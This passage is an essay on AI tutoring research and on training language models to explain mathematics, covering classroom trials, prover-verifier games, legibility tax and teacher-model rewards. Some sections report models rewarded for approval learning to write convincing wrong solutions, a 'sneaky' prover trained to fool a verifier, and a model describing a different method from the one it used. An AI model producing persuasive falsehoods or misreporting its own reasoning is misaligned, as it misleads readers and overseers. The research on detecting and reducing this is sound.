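Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the next exam, while use of the proof reviewer had no detectable connection with exam results. This doesn't prove that the chatbot did harm. Students with less confidence in their own ability used both tools more, and although the analysis accounted for this, the students who used the chatbot more may have differed from the others in other ways.

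A similar problem affects a promising result in statistics. In *Beyond Access* (2026), undergraduates who used a language model with guidance scored 23 points higher on a quiz taken without help than those who did not use one, and 16 points higher than those who used one freely. The first difference could plausibly be anything from 5 to 39 points, and the second might be zero. The researchers also sorted students by how they had used the model rather than by their assigned group. Students who follow guidance may be more diligent and would perhaps have done better anyway. The group with free access had the highest average on the last practice set, so practice scores did not predict the quiz results.

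Outside experiments, students choose how to use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial learning platover the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It relies on AI being able to do some problems for students more easily than others, and on students having less opportunity to use it under supervision. It concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. It also cites three experiments from 2026 in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but made them give up sooner and do worse once they had to work without it.

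### What makes the difference?

These results fit together fairly well if students learn mainly from the reasoning they do themselves. In Turkey, the plain chatbot let students skip that reasoning. The tutors at Harvard and in Britain asked for an attempt first, and the proof reviewer could not help until a student had written something. Hamami and Morris's account of proofs gives a reason to expect this, because someone who copies a solution doesn't have to make any of the decisions behind it.

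This also explains why the timing of the answer matters. A student who has tried the problem about parallel lines and got a slope of 2 can compare the solution with their own attempt and find out what went wrong, but a student who sees the solution first has nothing to compare it with.

A good tutor also works out why the student made a mistake. The student who thinks the slope is 2 needs different help from one who doesn't know that parallel lines have equal slopes. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) presents two versions of AI tutoring built around students' mistakes. One explains the student's particular error, and the other asks questions after each mistake until the student reaches a correct response.

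The British trial suggests that diagnosing a student's mistake is not enough. Its written hints also addressed the particular mistake, but they helped less than a conversation. One likely reason is that a tutor who has misjudged a student can notice this from the student's reply and try something else.

Withholding answers isn't always better. In another experiment covered by *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without AI on an exam they took alone. Restricted access produced a gain of only 0.13, which could have been due to chance. The students had an incentive to do well on this exam. People who want to learn may use a full solution to check their thinking, and restrictions may hinder them.

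Questions can also go on for too long. When the British tutors changed LearnLM's messages, they most commonly did so to adjust the pace, often because its questions were wearing students out. One tutor described LearnLM asking a child to think more deeply about an answer when the child had already understood and wanted to leave.

We can't yet say how much each of these features contributes. The hint version tested in Turkey withheld answers and was also given the correct solution and notes on common mistakes, so any of the three might have prevented the harm.

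### Whose insight did the students learn?

In the trials where AI tutors did best, people had supplied much of the insight. Kestin gave his tutor the notes he would have used in class. LearnLM received an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. The teachers in Turkey wrote the solutions for the hint version and listed the mistakes to expect.

Machines can also write teaching material. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people problems in algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two groups with hints did not differ significantly from each other. So a model can explain familiar mathematics about as well as a person, at least in short hints.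 ChatGPT presumably learned to do this from the many explanations of algebra that people have published.

These trials therefore show that machines can pass on human insight if students do enough of the reasoning themselves, but not that a machine can pass on an insight of its own. For a new idea, such as the long chain of theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, no teacher has a list of common mistakes or can reliably correct the tutor's messages, so the tutor would have to discover what confuses people by talking to them. The grandmaster experiment comes closer to testing whether machines can teach their own insights, because the concepts came from the machine, but it was too small to settle the question.

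## Can machines be trained to explain and not only to convince?

Training makes a language model more likely to produce whatever earns a reward, so a model will learn to explain well only if its reward depends on good explanations, or on something that usually comes with them. Developers have mostly rewarded correct answers and proofs that pass a checker. A few researchers have tried rewarding solutions that a weaker reader can check, or explanations that help a learner.

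### Rewarding correctness or approval

A proof checker gives no credit for clarity, and neither does a program that only compares final answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many mistakes as with solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

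Formal proofs have a similar problem. *ProofJudge* (2026) notes that AI-written Lean proofs often lack the structure that Mathlib's reviewers look for, especially a division into reusable lemmas. Rewarding proofs that resemble Mathlib's wouldn't necessarily help. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which compares OpenAI's Lean library with Mathlib, points out that two proofs can take the same steps under different names. A reward based on the text would mostly teach a model Mathlib's naming conventions.

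Rewarding a model for its readers' approval can make its answers more persuasive without making them more correct. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for convincing a smaller one, which stood in for the reader, the larger model learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Training the small model on these solutions made it harder to fool, but the researchers found no clear sign that people could judge the larger model's later solutions any better.

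### Solutions that a weaker model can check

To reward correctness and clarity together, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model, and the verifier is a small one that took about a thousandth as much computing to train. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.
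2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and concluded that the father was 75.

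The reward depends on how a solution's score from the verifier compares with the average for that problem. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average gets a reward of 0.5, and an incorrect one with the same score gets −0.5. Every solution that isn't above average gets −1, even if it is correct. So a correct solution with a below-average score gets a lower reward than an incorrect one that scores 0.5 above average. Training went less well when the researchers always rewarded correct solutions more than incorrect ones, even though that rule seems more sensible.

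Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could judge these solutions just as well as those the model had written before the game. But the model's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with a reward for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with the reward for correct answers alone.

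They suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver got 57.0% of a set of school problems right, and the translator that rewrote its solutions got 56.9%. A prover they trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator only has to keep the solver's answer, so it may replace the solver's reasoning, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers by one method and described another.

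More capable models don't necessarily write reasoning that weaker ones can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models longer and longer portions of the reasoning of 12 larger ones, and recorded how often the small models got the answer right. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came 11th in helping the small models. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate, and it helped them the most.

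A reader can easily check a solution and still not understand it, as with McKay's proof when the p = 2 argument is left out. People are also less reliable than the verifiers in the theory of interactive proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get even a prescribed check wrong, and that an honest model may fail to answer a reasonable question.

### Rewarding what a learner can do

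In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) base a teacher model's reward on how its explanations affect a student model. The teacher is given a problem and its correct solution, so it only has to write an explanation that connects the two. The student then reads the problem and the explanation. The teacher's reward increases with the probability that the student assigns to the correct solution.

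The reward R has two parts:

R = S − λG

S = average of ln p + α × lowest ln p

G = average of g + α × largest g

Here p is the probability the student gives to each word of the solution after reading the explanation. For each word of the explanation, g measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of the teacher, which is given the solution. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 1 and the student gives it q, then g = −ln q. The weight λ sets how much g counts, and α adds weight to the worst single word.

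Without G, the teacher could do very well by only stating the answer. Suppose the problem is to add the numbers from 1 to 100. One explanation pairs the numbers so that each pair adds up to 101, and the other gives only the total, 5,050. For simplicity, assume that each explanation has two words, the teacher is certain of every word it writes, and both weights are 1.

| | Pairs the numbers | States the answer |
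|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities for the solution | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| S | −0.31 − 0.51 = −0.82 | −0.01 − 0.01 = −0.02 |
| Student's probabilities for the explanation | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.4 |
| G | 0.46 + 0.69 = 1.15 | 2.76 + 4.61 = 7.37 |
| R | −1.97 | −7.39 |

The bare answer makes the solution more probable, but the student had no reason to expect it, so the explanation with pairs wins easily.

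This reward favours something like a motivated proof, in which each step is a reasonable thing to try. It also penalises good ideas that surprise the student, such as introducing 2abcd into the proof about sums of two squares. A teacher can reduce this penalty by preparing the student for the idea, as the p = 2 argument prepares readers for McKay's lists.

Cetin and colleagues trained student models on a small teacher model's explanations of about 17,000 problems, then tested the students on new problems in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained similar students on reasoning that came from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times the teacher's size, and that other software had tidied up. The table gives average scores on three tests.

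| Student | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The teacher's lead is small, and one of the tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 1.1 points. A second experiment is more informative. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations of each problem, and the researchers ranked them by reward. They then trained 16 students, each on the explanations of one rank. The correlation between rank and test performance was over 0.89. So explanations that made one solution more probable also tended to help students solve other problems, which is what a transfer test measures.

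### Can simulated students stand in for people?

Developers could train a tutor in the same way, by letting it talk to a model that plays a student and rewarding the tutor if the student then solves a new problem alone. Cetin and colleagues also suggest training the teacher and the student together, so the explanations change as the student learns. Training with simulated students would be much faster than testing every version of a tutor in schools, but it would produce good tutors only if the simulated students learned enough like real ones.

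The best evidence that models can stand in for people comes from the prover-verifier game. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training involving only a small model made solutions easier for people to check. But those people were checking school arithmetic for mistakes rather than learning from it. Roytburg and colleagues found that different small models largely agreed about whose reasoning was most helpful, but people might disagree with all of them.

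Simulated students also differ from real ones in obvious ways. Cetin and colleagues' simulated students trained on thousands of explanations without getting tired. In the British tutoring trial, human tutors often had to adjust the pace because LearnLM's questions were wearing children out. In the Turkish trial, students copied solutions they could have worked out themselves. A simulated student will tire or copy only if its developers build it to, and they would need data from real students to do that well. For now, simulated students seem most useful for weeding out bad explanations before a trial with people.

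### Proofs that people can follow

Changing the training data may help as much as changing the reward. The Next Web quotes Gowers complaining that models are trained on "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) had already called for training material that records how people discover proofs, based on George Pólya's 1949 idea of a motivated proof.

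Gowers's group at Cambridge is building a database of such proofs in a structured format. It also hopes to find a finite set of types of move that can generate every proof people would consider motivated. To do this, it must define exactly what counts as pulling a rabbit out of a hat. One clear case, from *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022), is choosing a particular object that isn't in any sense present in the current state of the problem. AlphaProof's use of ab + 1 looks like an example, and Venkatesh's solution shows how to avoid it.

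By March 2026 the group had a working prototype, built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, of a platform where people can enter proofs. Gowers (2026) called it very preliminary, so it is too early to know whether the database will help models or people.

Shortening a proof is easier to automate. Letovsky suggests searching through equivalent versions of a machine's proof for one that is easier to understand, for instance by defining a concept for each recurring pattern. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measured how much text a model could cut from a correct solution without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions to contest problems were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Asking models to be concise shortened their solutions, but the share that were correct and complete typically fell by 5.5 percentage points after a mild request and 10.9 after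 a strong one, because models left out difficult steps.

A kernel would catch such omissions in a formal proof, but a short formal proof can still be obscure. A program that searched only for the shortest proof about sums of two squares might well choose the algebraic proof over the Gaussian one. Sernau's readers' edition of the Riemann proof is much longer than his compact edition.

Other tools connect formal proofs with ordinary language. *Visored* (2026) checks proofs that a language model writes in a restricted form of mathematical English, and shows which step fails. Developers could also use its verdict on each step as a reward, which would give a model more guidance than a single verdict on the whole proof. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) links a written proof to a Lean version, so a reader can try a step on a concrete example or trace what it depends on. In a lab study, people described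 proofs after using either this tool or a chatbot, and an instructor preferred the descriptions by those who had used the tool. Describing a proof well suggests understanding, but adapting it to another problem would be stronger evidence.

### Is explaining harder than formalising?

Farmer predicted in July 2026 that AI would remain better at formalising proofs than at explaining them. He thinks translating Lean into English is relatively easy but will produce text as focused on certification as the original. In his view, people need "autoexplanation", which requires a deep understanding of both the mathematical context and the audience.

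Most of what happened in 2026 fits this view. *From Solvers to Research* records that by April, researchers had automatically formalised the general topology in James Munkres's textbook *Topology*. AI agents then formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and the classification of finite simple groups in 24. Explanations have come much more slowly. Programs checked the Riemann proof within about a day, but weeks later people still can't use its main idea on their own, even with a written proof of more than 550 pages.

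However, this comparison favours formalisation. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem started from texts by people who understood it, whereas nobody had explained the Riemann proof before. Models explain familiar mathematics much better, as ChatGPT's algebra hints showed. Developers have also had a reliable and easily computed reward for formal proofs, but nothing as good for explanations. The evidence therefore supports Farmer's claim that explanation lags behind, but not his further claim that it requires human creativity and intelligence.

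Petrov and colleagues' results suggest that some explanatory skills will improve as models get better at mathematics, while others may not. They asked models to solve problems using a particular technique, as a teacher might do for a class that hasn't learned any other. More accurate models usually did better at this, with a correlation of 0.89, partly because a wrong solution counted as a failure. Accuracy was much less closely related to how concise or easy to follow the solutions were. Other models judged most of these qualities, so human readers might rate the solutions differently.

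### How much work will be left for the reader?

There is a good case that machine explanations will soon be as useful as the best human ones. Cetin and colleagues' small teacher model wrote useful explanations even before they trained it with their reward. Students who learned from the best of its 16 explanations of each problem improved 90% as much as those who learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A stronger model could write thousands of explanations of the theta lifts in the Riemann proof, check the mathematics in Lean, and keep those that helped readers most. It could also write one version for topologists and another for analysts, and answer questions from both, which Thurston couldn't do for the 1,200 people who received his notes. If readers could then use the method on new problems, it would be hard to say what the explanations lacked.

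The argument for the reader's own effort starts from Hamami and Morris's condition that readers must reach the decisions behind a proof by their own reasoning. Gamburd describes enlightenment as an event in a single mind, when a person sees why something is true. He recalls that John Locke recommended mathematics as a way to make people "reasonable creatures", who would trace Pythagoras's theorem back to its reasons instead of taking Euclid's word for it. The school trials give this view some support, since students with a plain chatbot did better during practice but worse in the exam.

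These two views are compatible. A machine could write better explanations than any person and still leave its readers with work to do, as good textbooks do with exercises. If developers reward immediate approval, a model may learn to remove every difficulty, including those that readers would have learned from. Rewarding what readers can do without help a month later would favor explanations that leave some difficulties in.
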